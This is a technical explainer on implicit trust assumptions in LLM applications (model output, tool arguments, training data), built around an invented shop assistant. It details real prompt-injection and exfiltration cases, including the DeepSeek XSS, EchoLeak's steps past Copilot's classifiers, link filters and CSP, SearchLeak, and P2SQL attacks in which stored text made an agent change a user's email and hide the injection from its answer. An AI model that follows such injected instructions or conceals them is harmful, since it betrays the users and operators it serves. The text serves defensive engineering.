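# Implicit trust assumptions in LLM applications: model output, tool arguments and training data, and how to test them

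## How an LLM application works and what it takes on trust

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a sequence of text and computes what text is likely to follow. By itself, it cannot look up an order, move money or send a letter. An LLM application is the software that developers build around a model so that its text can lead to actions like these. In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) define an LLM system as a set of software components that put a model to use, including a user interface, databases and modules that process input and output. They point out that such a system inherits the threats to ordinary software and adds new ones that come from the model and from how developers connect it to everything else.

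An implicit trust assumption is a condition that a system needs for its security but that its builders neither state nor check. Developers overlook these conditions because they hold in ordinary use. Most of the damage in LLM applications comes from three such assumptions: that the model's output is safe to pass on, that the model's request to run a function matches what the user wanted, and that nobody tampered with the data the model learned from.

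An invented example will carry the discussion. An online shop runs a support assistant for its staff. The assistant reads customer tickets, and the shop's developers have given it five tools, meaning functions that the application will run when the model's output asks for them:

- `get_order(order_id)` looks up an order.
- `run_query(sql)` runs a query on the shop's database.
- `fetch_url(url)` retrieves a web page.
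- `refund(order_id, amount)` pays money back.
- `send_email(to, body)` sends a message to any address.

The assistant's replies appear as HTML in the browser of whoever is on duty. The model comes from a vendor, and once a month the shop fine-tunes it (trains it further) on the tickets staff have closed.

### One request, step by step

A customer writes that the teapot in order 48213 arrived with a cracked lid. She links to a page with a photo and asks for a refund. A staff member opens the ticket and types "deal with this one".

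1. The application builds a prompt. It starts from a template: fixed text by the developers (the system prompt, which sets out the refund policy and describes the tools) with gaps in it. Code fills the gaps with the staff member's request, the ticket, and a couple of help-centre articles that a search step has found. A tokenizer then cuts the whole thing into tokens, which are word fragments with a number each, and the model receives one long list of numbers.
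2. The model extends the list. What comes out is either prose or a tool call, a structured request that names a function for the application to run. Here it is `get_order(order_id="48213")`. The value 48213 is a tool argument. So far nothing has happened. The tool call is text, like everything else the model produces.
3. Application code parses that text, finds a function of that name and runs it under the application's own credentials. The database receives a request from a client it knows. Nothing in the request records that a customer's message lies behind it.
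4. The application appends the result to the sequence and calls the model again. The second pass yields a call to `fetch_url` for the photo page, the third a call to `refund`, the fourth an email to the customer. The loop stops when the model produces plain text with no tool call in it, and the browser displays that text.

When people speak of an agent, they usually mean step 4. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a list of risks maintained by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes such systems as calling a model repeatedly, with the output of earlier calls steering later ones. This matters for security because whatever enters the sequence on one pass stays there for the next. The contents of the photo page are still in the model's input when it produces the refund.

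A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. In a conventional web shop, the obvious boundary is the form where the customer types, so the developer checks the input there. The support assistant has that boundary and several more. The ticket and the web page each cross one when they enter the prompt. The model's text crosses another when code turns it into a function call, and another when the browser renders it. A customer's words can therefore pass the form's check as harmless prose, then do harm when the model turns them into a function call that appears to come from inside the shop.

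Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) make much the same complaint about the research literature in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*. They observe that surveys of classic web security generally assume deterministic processing and clear trust boundaries, while many surveys of LLM security treat the model as the attacker's final target. They instead describe the model as a conduit through which old web flaws reach the browser and the server.

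### Why the model has no dependable marker for instructions

Most of those crossings would be much less worrying if the model could reliably tell the shop's policy from something a customer wrote. Developers try to mark the difference, usually with role tags. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes these as special markers that divide the sequence into system text, user text, the model's own reasoning and tool results. The tags are meant to stop low-privilege text from taking on the authority of high-privilege text.

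The tags sit in the same stream as the text they mark. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026), a study of the templates from step 1, describes the boundary as purely textual, since the model gets one flat token stream and must infer which spans carry authority. During training, a model learns only a tendency to treat text after a "system" tag differently from text after a "tool" tag. No component inside the model stops a sentence from a web page from influencing the next token.

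In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared prompt injection with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. For decades, attackers typed fragments of SQL, the language of database queries, into web forms, and careless programs pasted those fragments into their own queries. Parameterised queries fixed this by supplying the command and the values separately, so that the database engine can never interpret a value as a command. David C argues that LLMs have no equivalent because they don't distinguish data from instructions; there is "only ever 'next token'". He says every current defence tries to impose that distinction on a technology that lacks it, and concludes that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection.

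That conclusion is a prediction from how current models work, not a proof, and people are working on designs that could overturn it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists several candidates, including typed regions of the context, data blocks that cannot act as instructions, and external policy engines that decide which content may authorise an action. According to the survey, the difficulty is making the labels effective. For now, it rates delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering that does not create a hard security boundary.

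*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally characterised this separation for single-turn models, and offered a dataset and a proxy measure that need no access to a model's internals. It treats separation as a matter of degree, whereas a parameterised query separates the two completely. High scores can also mislead. Ye and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which human attackers, and attacks that adapt to the defence, had success rates approaching 100% against models with near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks. Adaptive attackers can adjust and retry, so this is not the chance that any one hostile ticket works, but a shop that accepts tickets from the public lets people retry too.

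Prompt injection uses text that exploits the missing marker to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the user types that text. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot to drop its earlier instructions and reveal its hidden rules. In an indirect injection, the text arrives in content the model reads. David C's example is a recruiting system that scores CVs, and a candidate whose CV contains a hidden line telling the system to approve it. In the shop, the photo page might contain a sentence asking for the word PINEAPPLE at the end of every reply. If the word appears on the staff member's screen, the assistant has followed an instruction from a stranger's web page. The sentence could be white on a white background. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* notes that an injection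 need not be visible to people as long as the model parses it.

Whether a prompt injection is direct or indirect depends on whom the application counts as its user. The shop's users are its staff, so a hostile ticket is an indirect injection. If the shop put the same assistant in a chat window for customers, the same words would be a direct injection. According to SC Media, a security trade publication, OWASP in 2023 tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaks, where users persuade a model to ignore its safety rules, and by 2025 distinguished direct from indirect techniques more clearly. OWASP's definition is still the wider one, since it includes any prompt that alters the model's behaviour in unintended ways, with or without an attacker.

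### Trusted, trustworthy, and merely assumed

In security engineering, a component is trusted if the system relies on it, so that its failure can break the system's security. It is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. If the shop's `refund` function pays whatever amount appears in the tool call, the shop trusts the model with its money, even if nobody has considered how reliable the model is.

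Now suppose a developer adds a check that compares the amount with the price in the order record. The shop then trusts the check and the order record for the amount instead of the model, which is no more trustworthy than before. This is usually safer, because a comparison of two numbers works the same way no matter what a customer writes. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* recommends the same approach in general, treating the model "as any other user" and validating its output before it reaches backend functions.

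The same `refund` function shows how an implicit trust assumption differs from a stated requirement, an accepted risk and a bug. "No refund may exceed the price of the order" is a stated requirement if it is in the specification and somebody tests it. If the team writes down that the assistant may occasionally pay out up to 20 euros wrongly, estimates the yearly cost, and a manager signs off on it, the shop has an accepted risk. If the check exists but compares the amount with the price before discounts, that is a bug, because the code departs from what its author intended.

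Code that relies on an implicit assumption does exactly what its developer intended. The developer assumed, probably without putting it into words, that the amount is right because the model got it from the order. Every test passes because the test tickets come from colleagues posing as honest customers. Nothing looks broken until someone has a reason to make the model get the amount from somewhere other than the order.

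A team can make its implicit assumptions explicit by writing them in an assumption register, a table that records who could make each assumption false. The team can then enforce each assumption or accept the risk. David C wants owners of LLM systems to accept prompt injection as a residual risk that no product removes. He adds that a system whose security can't tolerate that risk may be a poor use of an LLM.

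One common assumption is that the system prompt will stay secret. A developer who stores a database password there relies on nobody ever getting the model to repeat it, but rarely says so. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, OWASP now tells developers to assume that people can discover the system prompt, to keep credentials out of it, and not to use it as the only control on who may do what.

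### Security is not accuracy

A model's output can be accurate and still be unsafe to use, so a more accurate model is not necessarily a safer component. OWASP describes a chat-style front end to a database in which a user asks for a query that deletes every table. The model translates the request correctly, and if nothing checks the query before it runs, the data is lost. In the shop, a summary that accurately quotes a ticket will include any HTML the customer put in it, and the staff member's browser will interpret that HTML. An output can also be false without harming security, as when a reply calls a green teapot blue.

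OWASP's output-handling entry covers what happens to text before it passes to other components, and a separate heading covers reliance on the text's accuracy. The two concerns overlap when output drives tools. A model that misreads an order number can refund the wrong customer without any attack, and OWASP lists such errors, along with injection, among the triggers of excessive agency. Any output therefore needs checking both for accuracy and for what it can do in the component that receives it. Restricting what output can do also limits the damage from mistakes. For example, a refund cap blocks an excessive amount whether the model invented it or an attacker supplied it.

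### Two routes in for an outsider

The customer with the teapot has no account on the shop's systems and no access to the model, but she can still influence the model's output in two ways.

One route is through what the model reads now, which includes her ticket, the page she links to, and anything she has placed where the search step will find it. The text has to be in the sequence when the model runs, so a shop that keeps full logs can find it afterwards. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary, points out that an injection in a document store or an assistant's saved memory affects every later session that reads from it.

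The other route is through the model's training. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. When staff close the teapot ticket, it joins the month's training set, and its wording very slightly changes the numbers that make up the model that will answer other people's tickets next month. The vendor's base model raises the same issue, because its training text came from sources the shop never saw. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* distinguishes pre-training (learning from general data) from fine-tuning, and warns that poisoning may plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. The text that caused the behaviour need not be in the prompt when that happens, in which case the request logs won't contain it.

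OWASP also counts tampering with embedding data, the numerical index that a search step uses to find documents, as poisoning. For tracing an attack, it is more useful to group a planted help-centre article with the first route, because the model never trained on the article and deleting it ends its influence. Deleting a ticket from last month's training set, by contrast, does not change a model that has already learned from it.

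### How OWASP divides the matter

The 2025 edition of OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, the list most practitioners know, covers these assumptions in three entries. Improper output handling is insufficient validation of model output before it goes to other components. Excessive agency lets unexpected or manipulated output lead to damaging actions because the application has too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy. Data and model poisoning covers manipulation of what the model learns from. Prompt injection has its own entry at the top of the list. Attackers often use it to exploit the first two weaknesses, but it isn't necessary for either.

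Singh and colleagues matched each entry to the closest classes in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's standard catalogue of software flaws. The matches show how much the entries overlap with kinds of flaws that were already known.

| OWASP entry | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | What it looks like in the shop | Closest CWE classes, after Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | The staff browser interprets HTML that came from a ticket | Improper encoding or escaping of output; deserialization of untrusted data |
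| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | An assistant that only needs to read orders can also run any SQL | Missing authorization; missing authentication for a critical function |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Closed tickets enter the monthly fine-tuning unexamined | Insufficient verification of data authenticity; improper verification of a cryptographic signature |

A new edition, which OWASP (2026) dates to August 3, 2026, has replaced the 2025 one. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, it kept all ten categories and reordered eight of them. It also broadened the name of system prompt leakage to hidden context exposure. The three entries in the table remain, with the ranks shown there.

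OWASP changed its method more than its categories. Invicti reports that OWASP checked the practitioners' vote against 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, and gave the vote three quarters of the weight. The vote and the incidents agreed on excessive agency but differed widely on prompt injection, which stayed first because of the vote and would have missed the list on incident counts alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the counts can't establish it, because they would also be low if attackers seldom tried injection or if victims never traced a strange refund back to a sentence in a ticket.

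Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth on OWASP's list, but ranks are relative, so the fall doesn't show that developers have dealt with the problem. The entry's scope also grew. According to Invicti, it now includes terminals that interpret control codes and programs that automatically fetch external resources named in a model's output. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, drew the broader lesson that developers should build systems "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and put enforceable controls around what those systems can access, decide and do.

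OWASP has had a separate top ten for agentic applications since December 2025. According to Invicti, the earlier list covers the model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers the model as an actor with tools and memory. Both lists apply to the shop's assistant, because it drafts text for staff and also pays refunds.

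## The assumption that model output is harmless text

Few developers would defend sending a language model's output straight into a browser or a database. A lot of code does it anyway, and the reasoning behind that code goes roughly like this:

1. The model is a component of our application.
2. Our components produce data, not attacks.
3. So nothing needs to check the model's output before another component uses it.

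The second premise holds for much of the shop's software. For example, the function that adds up the prices in an order returns a number, and a customer can change that number only by ordering different things. But anyone whose text enters the prompt can influence the model's output, and the model can copy, translate, decode or rearrange text into nearly any string. The shop therefore can't tell who chose the words just from knowing that its own component produced them.

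Web developers long ago made a similar mistake with databases. They trusted the database because it was their own component, and their programs pasted customers' names and comments from it into web pages until somebody registered a name containing a script. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) treats the model as a carrier of attacks, as do Singh and colleagues. The flaw usually lies in a component that already trusted its input too much. The security firm Quarkslab describes an exercise in which its testers got from a low-privileged account to an administrator's by chaining LLM flaws with ordinary web flaws, beginning with the application's trust in the LLM.

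### The same string in different sinks

A sink is a component that interprets or acts on what it receives, such as a browser, a database or a shell. Suppose the model outputs this:

`<b>PINEAPPLE</b> {{ 6 * 7 }}`

The string has no effect in a log file. A browser that receives it as HTML shows PINEAPPLE in bold, then the braces and the sum exactly as written. Jinja2, a Python template library, leaves the bold tags unchanged and replaces the braces and their contents with 42. A database stores the whole string unchanged if the program passes it as a value, but reports a syntax error if the program tries to run it as a query.

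Whether an output is safe depends on where it is going, which is why OWASP recommends context-aware output encoding. Encoding replaces the characters that have a special meaning in a particular sink with equivalents that the sink treats as ordinary text. For HTML, `<` becomes `&lt;`, and the browser displays an angle bracket instead of starting a tag. HTML encoding doesn't change double braces, so Jinja2 would still evaluate the expression inside them. A general "clean the output" step right after the model therefore can't work for every sink. The code that passes text to a sink has to do the encoding, because the sink is known only at that point.

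### A browser rendering HTML

In Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI*, a security researcher who signs as Johann describes testing DeepSeek's chat site about two weeks after the company released its R1-Lite model. He asked the model for a bulleted list of strings that testers use to find cross-site scripting (XSS), a flaw that lets an outsider's script run in another user's browser. The site inserted the model's answer into the page as live HTML, and one of the strings ran, although Johann had not typed any of them himself.

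Attacking his own account was of little use, so Johann looked for a way to get his text into another person's chat. DeepSeek let users upload documents for analysis, so he wrote a text file containing an encoded string and an instruction to decode it and print only the result. When a user uploaded the file, the model decoded the string into HTML containing a script, which the browser ran in the user's session. The site kept the session token, which proves who has logged in, in browser storage that any script on the page could read. Johann's demonstration only displayed the token in a pop-up, but a small addition to the script would have sent it to an attacker, who could then have taken over the account. DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day after he reported it.

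The attacker controls a file and the model decodes the string in it, but the fault is in the page, which treats the model's answer as HTML. Johann encoded the string because firewalls and models often reject obvious scripts. A filter on the upload would have found only meaningless letters, since the dangerous string didn't exist until the model wrote it. This is a strong reason to check the output, however the application handles its inputs.

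Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian call the DeepSeek case reflected XSS because the script comes back at once to the user whose chat produced it. They point out that the same flaw becomes stored XSS if the application saves the output and shows it to someone else. In the shop, a manager might later open a ticket summary that contains the script, which would then run with the manager's rights.

The basic fix is to HTML-encode the model's text before adding it to the page. Most products also need headings and lists, so they let the model write Markdown, which a renderer converts to HTML. The renderer should ignore any raw HTML in the text and output only elements on a short list of permitted ones. OWASP also recommends a strict Content Security Policy (CSP), a set of rules sent with the page that limits where the browser may load scripts and images from. A session cookie that scripts can't read would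 have protected the token from theft, but a script running in the page could still have acted as the user while the page was open.

### Images that load by themselves

A page can leak data without running any script. When a browser finds an image in a page, it immediately requests the image from its address, and the server there records the request. If an attacker gets the model to write an image address that points to the attacker's server and ends in private data, the data ends up in the attacker's log. HTML-encoding the model's output doesn't prevent this if the page then renders the Markdown, because Markdown's image notation contains no angle brackets.

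In the shop example, a customer's ticket might ask the assistant to end its reply with an image from the customer's own server and to put the previous customer's address in the image's file name. The ticket's writer controls the instruction and the server but doesn't know the address. The model finds it and writes it into the image URL. The fault lies in the page, which fetches images from any URL in the model's output and so sends the address to that server.

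Researchers at Aim Labs built a much more elaborate version against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's mail, files and chats to answer questions. They called it EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the discoverers' account. The attack started with an ordinary email from outside the company and got past four separate protections:

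1. Microsoft ran classifiers to catch injected instructions before they reached the model. The researchers worded the email as if its instructions were for the employee who received it, and never mentioned AI. The classifiers let it through.
2. The email told its reader to take the most sensitive information available and put it in a web address. Copilot removed external links and images from its answers, but it recognised only the common Markdown notation. It missed a variant that puts the address on a separate line.
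3. The page's CSP allowed images only from a list of domains, most of them Microsoft's own. One of those domains belonged to Teams and offered a service that fetched any address passed to it. The browser asked Teams for the image, and Teams asked the attacker's server, with the stolen data in the request.
4. Copilot normally names the documents it has used. The email asked its reader never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out.

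"Zero-click" here means the employee doesn't have to click anything. They still have to ask Copilot a question that makes its search retrieve the email, so the researchers wrote a long email that touched on many workplace topics. Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the chat history and the files it had retrieved. According to Ravia, no administrator setting could have prevented this.

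Microsoft's entry for CVE-2025-32711, as copied by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), has only one sentence of description, about "AI command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. It gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10. An earlier copy, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), classes the flaw as command injection. Microsoft later moved it to a broader class, for special elements in output that a downstream component uses, which is closer to what happened in the browser. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finalised the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw affected no customers.

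Ravia disagrees with the output-handling view about where the main fault was. He calls the fault an "LLM scope violation", because an outsider's email should never be able to direct the model to a company's internal data. He compares it to a program with few rights that gets a more privileged program to read files for it. This explains well how the secret got into the answer. As a remedy, he proposes a guardrail his company had developed to detect such violations at run time, but he concedes that natural-language inputs are extremely hard to validate. Blocking images from addresses the model wrote closes this channel however the email is worded, but it leaves others open, since a user may still click a link. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, recommends work on both sides, including isolating prompt scopes and sandboxing output.

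The channel was already familiar. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the attack an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products. His note, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, has the same title as Ravia's article.

The same problem returned in Copilot a year later. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that needed one click on a genuine Microsoft link. The link contained a search request, which Copilot followed as instructions. It searched the victim's mailbox and wrote the title of an email into the address of an image. Microsoft's protection turned any HTML in the answer into plain text, but only after the model had finished. The page displayed the answer as it arrived, so the browser had requested the image before the protection started. The CSP allowed images from Bing, and Bing's search-by-image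 service fetched the attacker's address, much as Teams had done in 2025.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on June 4, rates the flaw critical, with a score of 6.5, and lists it as fully mitigated and not exploited. Leaking even an email title can be serious because, as Varonis notes, titles often contain login codes.

In July 2025, between the two disclosures, Microsoft (2025) listed "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods" among its defences. Deterministic blocking is the right kind of control because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement, but blocking only known methods is a problem. In both attacks the researchers got past the existing block, in 2025 with an alternative notation and in 2026 by using a moment before the block applied. A stricter rule would allow only what the page needs. If the shop's assistant never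 has to show pictures, its renderer should drop every image. If it does need pictures, the model can give a product's number and the application can supply the image address. Varonis also recommends sanitising each piece of output when the page renders it, and removing from the CSP any domain that will fetch an address on request.

### A database running SQL that the model wrote

The shop's `run_query` tool accepts any SQL the model writes. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues tested such a design in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023) and named the resulting attack prompt-to-SQL (P2SQL) injection. They built a small job-listing site with a chatbot, using LangChain, a popular library for connecting models to other software.

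LangChain called the model twice to answer a question. It first sent a template containing the database's table structure, the user's question and a labelled blank for the SQL query, which the model filled in. LangChain then extracted the query, ran it, added the results to the same text and called the model again to write an answer. LangChain calls this a chain. A chain runs one query per question, while an agent can run several. Neither the chain nor the agent checked the model's queries before running them, and the database connection could read and change every table. Pedro and colleagues admit that this was naive, but they wanted to test how well the model worked as the only safeguard.

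The assumption that model output is harmless text did not hold up well in tests of a database chatbot. With LangChain's default prompt, the chatbot deleted a table when a user asked it to. The researchers then added a rule to the prompt telling the model to produce only queries that read data and to refuse anything else. A direct request to ignore the rule failed, but a longer input worked when it included a made-up record of the chatbot carrying out the same forbidden command. Another rule limited each user to their own data, and the researchers got around it by claiming to be a different user.

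In a stored attack, the attacker puts instructions in the description of a job posting, through the site's normal form, instead of typing them into the chatbot as in the direct attacks. When someone else asks the chatbot about the postings, the query returns the description, and the model treats part of it as a new task. One such posting made the agent replace another user's email address with the attacker's, which is enough to take over an account on many sites. The agent then answered the original question and left the malicious posting out of its answer.

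The researchers ran each attack 30 times on GPT-3.5. They also added a chatbot to an existing bookshop application, repeated the attacks there, and tried four defences.

| Attack | Success, chain | Success, agent | Defences that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table, no rule in the prompt | 100% | 100% | Read-only database role |
| Change a record, no rule | 100% | 100% | Read-only database role |
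| Read a whole table of users, no rule | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting; preloaded data |
| Delete a table despite a rule | 100% | 100% | Read-only database role |
| Read another user's data despite a rule | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting; preloaded data |
| Stored text replaces the chatbot's answer | 100% | 60% | Second model as a guard |
| Stored text makes the agent change an email address | Not possible | 100% | Read-only database role; second model as a guard |

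These percentages measure how often one carefully written input worked when repeated on the same model, not the chance that an arbitrary attempt succeeds. Pedro and colleagues also tested six other models, all now old. GPT-4 was the most resistant. According to the paper's results table, the stored attack on the email address failed against it, though a sentence in the text names a different attack. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address, but then revealed the attack in their answers or got stuck repeating the change.

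A current model may well refuse more of this. In 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested seven models on a related attack, in which a server makes web requests on an attacker's behalf, and still found large differences in how easily the models complied. A better model makes the attack less likely to succeed, but the fault lies in what the database connection can do, which a better model doesn't change.

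OWASP recommends parameterised queries, the usual defence against SQL injection, for all database operations that involve model output. This works when a developer has written the query and the model supplies only a value, such as an order number, but not when the model writes the entire query, because there is then no fixed command to keep the values separate from.

The remaining option is to limit what any query can do. Pedro and colleagues gave the chatbot its own database connection, with a role (a named set of permissions) that could only read, while the rest of the application kept its full rights. This stopped every attack that changed data, with almost no loss of speed. To protect private data, they rewrote each query so that any reference to the users table covered only the rows belonging to the person asking. A request for everyone's email address then returned only that person's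 address. The rewriting took about 1.9 milliseconds on average. Another defence, preloading, put the user's own data in the prompt beforehand so that the model had no need to query for it. This gets expensive when there is a lot of data.

The shop can get much the same effect from a view, a stored query that other queries can read like a table. `run_query` would connect with a role that can read only a view of orders without names or addresses. If the view shows different rows to different staff, it has to take their identity from the login, not from a setting that a model-written query could change. A time limit per query would also help, since a read-only query can still keep a database busy for an hour.

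Database permissions did not prevent one attack in the table, in which stored text replaced the chatbot's answer. Every query was legitimate and the user had the right to see every row, but the chatbot falsely said there were no jobs. Only the second model, which checked query results for signs of an attack before the first model saw them, caught this attack. The check added about 0.4 seconds per question, and the researchers consider it a partial measure because an attacker can try to fool the second model too.

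### A template engine

A template engine like Jinja2 evaluates expressions as well as inserting text, which is why the earlier example turned into 42. Developers rely on this evaluation when they write the templates themselves.

Model output can easily end up being run as a template. Suppose the shop's developer wants the assistant to draft replies that greet customers by name. The developer tells the model to write a placeholder for the name in Jinja2's double-brace notation, then runs the draft through Jinja2 to fill it in. This works in every test. If a customer then writes a ticket containing another expression in double braces and the model quotes it in the draft, the shop's server evaluates that expression.

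Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a real instance, from a study of LLM-based agents by Liu and colleagues, in which an application passed the model's response directly to Jinja2 as a template. The attacker had the model repeat an expression that used Python's own objects to reach the operating system and run a command. The fault was the application's decision to compile the response as a template. How far such an attack gets depends on the template engine, whether it runs in a restricted mode, and which objects the expression can reach.

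This sink has the cleanest fix of the four. The developer writes a fixed template with a placeholder for the reply and passes the model's text to the engine as the placeholder's value. The engine inserts values without evaluating them, so `{{ 6 * 7 }}` reaches the customer unchanged. If the name has to appear in the middle of the draft, the developer can use a plain search-and-replace on an agreed word. In an HTML email, the text still needs HTML encoding, which Jinja2 does only if the developer turns it on. OWASP lists unescaped model text in email templates as a route to phishing.

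### A code interpreter, by accident or on purpose

OWASP's first example of improper output handling is passing model output to a system shell or to a function such as `exec` or `eval`, which runs a string as code. Sometimes this is carelessness, as when a developer asks the model for a list of order numbers, gets back text that looks like a Python list, and calls `eval` to convert it. A JSON parser does the same job and can't run code. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian report that the LLMSmith project found 20 vulnerabilities along paths from prompts to code execution in 11 frameworks, so people who write libraries are careless in this way too.

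Model output is hardest to make safe when the product is meant to run what the model writes. Suppose the shop adds a `run_python` tool so that staff can ask for a chart of last month's refunds by product. Encoding doesn't help, because it makes text inert and this text has to run. An attacker who controls one sentence in a ticket the assistant has read can get the model to write a working program for them. There may be no coding error, and the fault, if there is one, is in what the program can access.

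Inspecting each program before running it is worthwhile if it takes little effort, but the shop shouldn't rely on it. A check for forbidden commands will catch some crude attempts, but a program can assemble a command's name while it runs. Many dangerous operations also have ordinary uses. A program that deletes a file, for example, may be cleaning up after itself. Asking a second model to review the code reintroduces the weakness that Pedro and colleagues found in their guard.

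The more useful approach is to assume that the program is hostile and ask what it could do from where it runs. Microsoft gives similar advice for agents in general: expect some attacks to succeed, and grant only the few short-lived privileges that a task needs. For the chart, that comes to something like this:

- The program runs in a separate virtual machine or a comparably strong sandbox, which the shop destroys afterwards.
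- It gets a copy of the refund amounts, dates and product names, without customers' details.
- The sandbox contains no passwords or access keys, including those that cloud providers make available to programs by default.
- It has no network connection, and it has limits on time, memory and disk space.

A hostile program under these limits can waste a minute of computing time, which the shop can tolerate, and draw a false chart. Isolation doesn't prevent false charts, just as the read-only role didn't prevent the false answer on the job site, so a person should check the figures before anybody acts on them.

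Developers will most want to relax the network rule, because programs often need to download packages. OWASP warns that models sometimes invent package names and that developers may then download malware. Installing approved packages in the sandbox beforehand avoids this problem. If some connection is unavoidable, EchoLeak and SearchLeak are reasons to check the list of permitted addresses closely, since any listed service that fetches other addresses or accepts uploads from strangers can be used to send data out.

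`run_query` is the same case on a smaller scale. The model's SQL is code that the shop wants to run, and the restricted role and view are the sandbox for it.

The chart then goes from the sandbox to a browser, which is again a sink. Some image formats, such as SVG, can contain scripts. The sandbox should return a plain bitmap or a table of numbers, and the page should encode any text that comes with it.

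## The assumption that a well-formed tool argument is a safe one

Browsers and template engines accept almost any text, but tool calls are more structured. The shop's developer declares that `refund` takes an order number and an amount, and a library rejects any call that doesn't fit. The library checks only the type and shape of the arguments, so a call that passes can still cost the shop money. This risk is easy to miss if the developer assumes that arguments are safe once they have been checked.

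AWS's guidance page *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* lists a cruder form of the mistake. Some teams validate what users type but not the parameters an agent produces, because they assume the model can't generate malformed output. Model providers now offer a feature that almost eliminates malformed output, which makes the mistake more tempting.

### How a schema constrains a tool call

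Models usually write tool calls in JSON, a text format for structured data. JSON Schema is a language for describing what a piece of JSON must look like. A schema for `refund` could be:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{5}$" },
    "amount": { "type": "number" }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
  "additionalProperties": false
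}
```

A validator accepts a call with order 48213 and amount 24. It rejects one that leaves out the amount, spells it in words or adds a third field.

The application can run the validator after the model has written the call. Alternatively, the provider can stop the model from writing an invalid call in the first place, a technique known as constrained decoding:

1. The provider compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which text may come next at each point.
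2. The model scores every token in its vocabulary, as it always does.
3. The sampler, the code that picks the next token, discards every token the grammar forbids at that point. Where the amount should begin, a digit is allowed and a letter is not.
4. The sampler picks from the remaining tokens, and the process repeats.

According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, strict tool use guarantees that tool inputs match the schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists some exceptions. A refusal or an answer that hits the length limit can break the schema, and a value from a fixed list can come back with different capitalization and no error.

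The larger security gap is that the grammar doesn't support `minimum`, `maximum` or limits on string length. Most of Anthropic's programming libraries remove these limits from the schema and put them in the field's description instead, where the model may not follow them. Some of the libraries then check the finished answer against the original schema. If a developer writes `"maximum": 50` and nothing checks the answer, a value above 50 can still get through. AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models* describes the same gaps in Amazon's service, which also treats a `default` value as a hint.

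The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard, introduced by Anthropic in 2024, for connecting models to tools. A developer publishes tools on an MCP server, each with a name, a description and an `inputSchema`. Since the July 28, 2026 release, that schema may use any JSON Schema 2020-12 keyword (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A developer can now write conditions ("if this field exceeds 10,000, that field is required") and alternatives (exactly one of two sets of fields).

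In *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, Caldeira (2026) built two versions of a bank-transfer tool with a rule that transfers above 10,000 dollars need an approval code. One version explained the rule in the tool's description, and the other enforced it with a condition in the schema. He sent both a transfer of 12,500 dollars without a code. With the schema condition, the server named the missing field, and the agent copied the code from its prompt and retried successfully. With the description alone, the call reached the bank's ledger, which refused it with an error too vague for the agent to act on.

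The ledger enforces the rule in both versions, and Caldeira wants to keep it that way. His approval code is a placeholder that anyone can read in the schema. A validator can check that the field contains the code, but not that anyone approved the transfer. Similarly, an agent acting on a hostile ticket can use the helpful error message to fix its call as easily as any other agent can.

Publishing a schema also doesn't mean that anything enforces it. *Tools* (2026), from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), requires servers to validate all tool inputs. Hungerford's *Measuring tool input schema fidelity*, which tested six schema features on 24 models, found that neither the TypeScript nor the Python library for MCP faithfully validates inputs against JSON Schema 2020-12 unless the developer adds a suitable validator. Some providers rejected certain schemas, including Anthropic's API when a schema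 had alternatives at its top level. A team that publishes a strict schema should send its own server a few invalid calls to check whether it rejects them.

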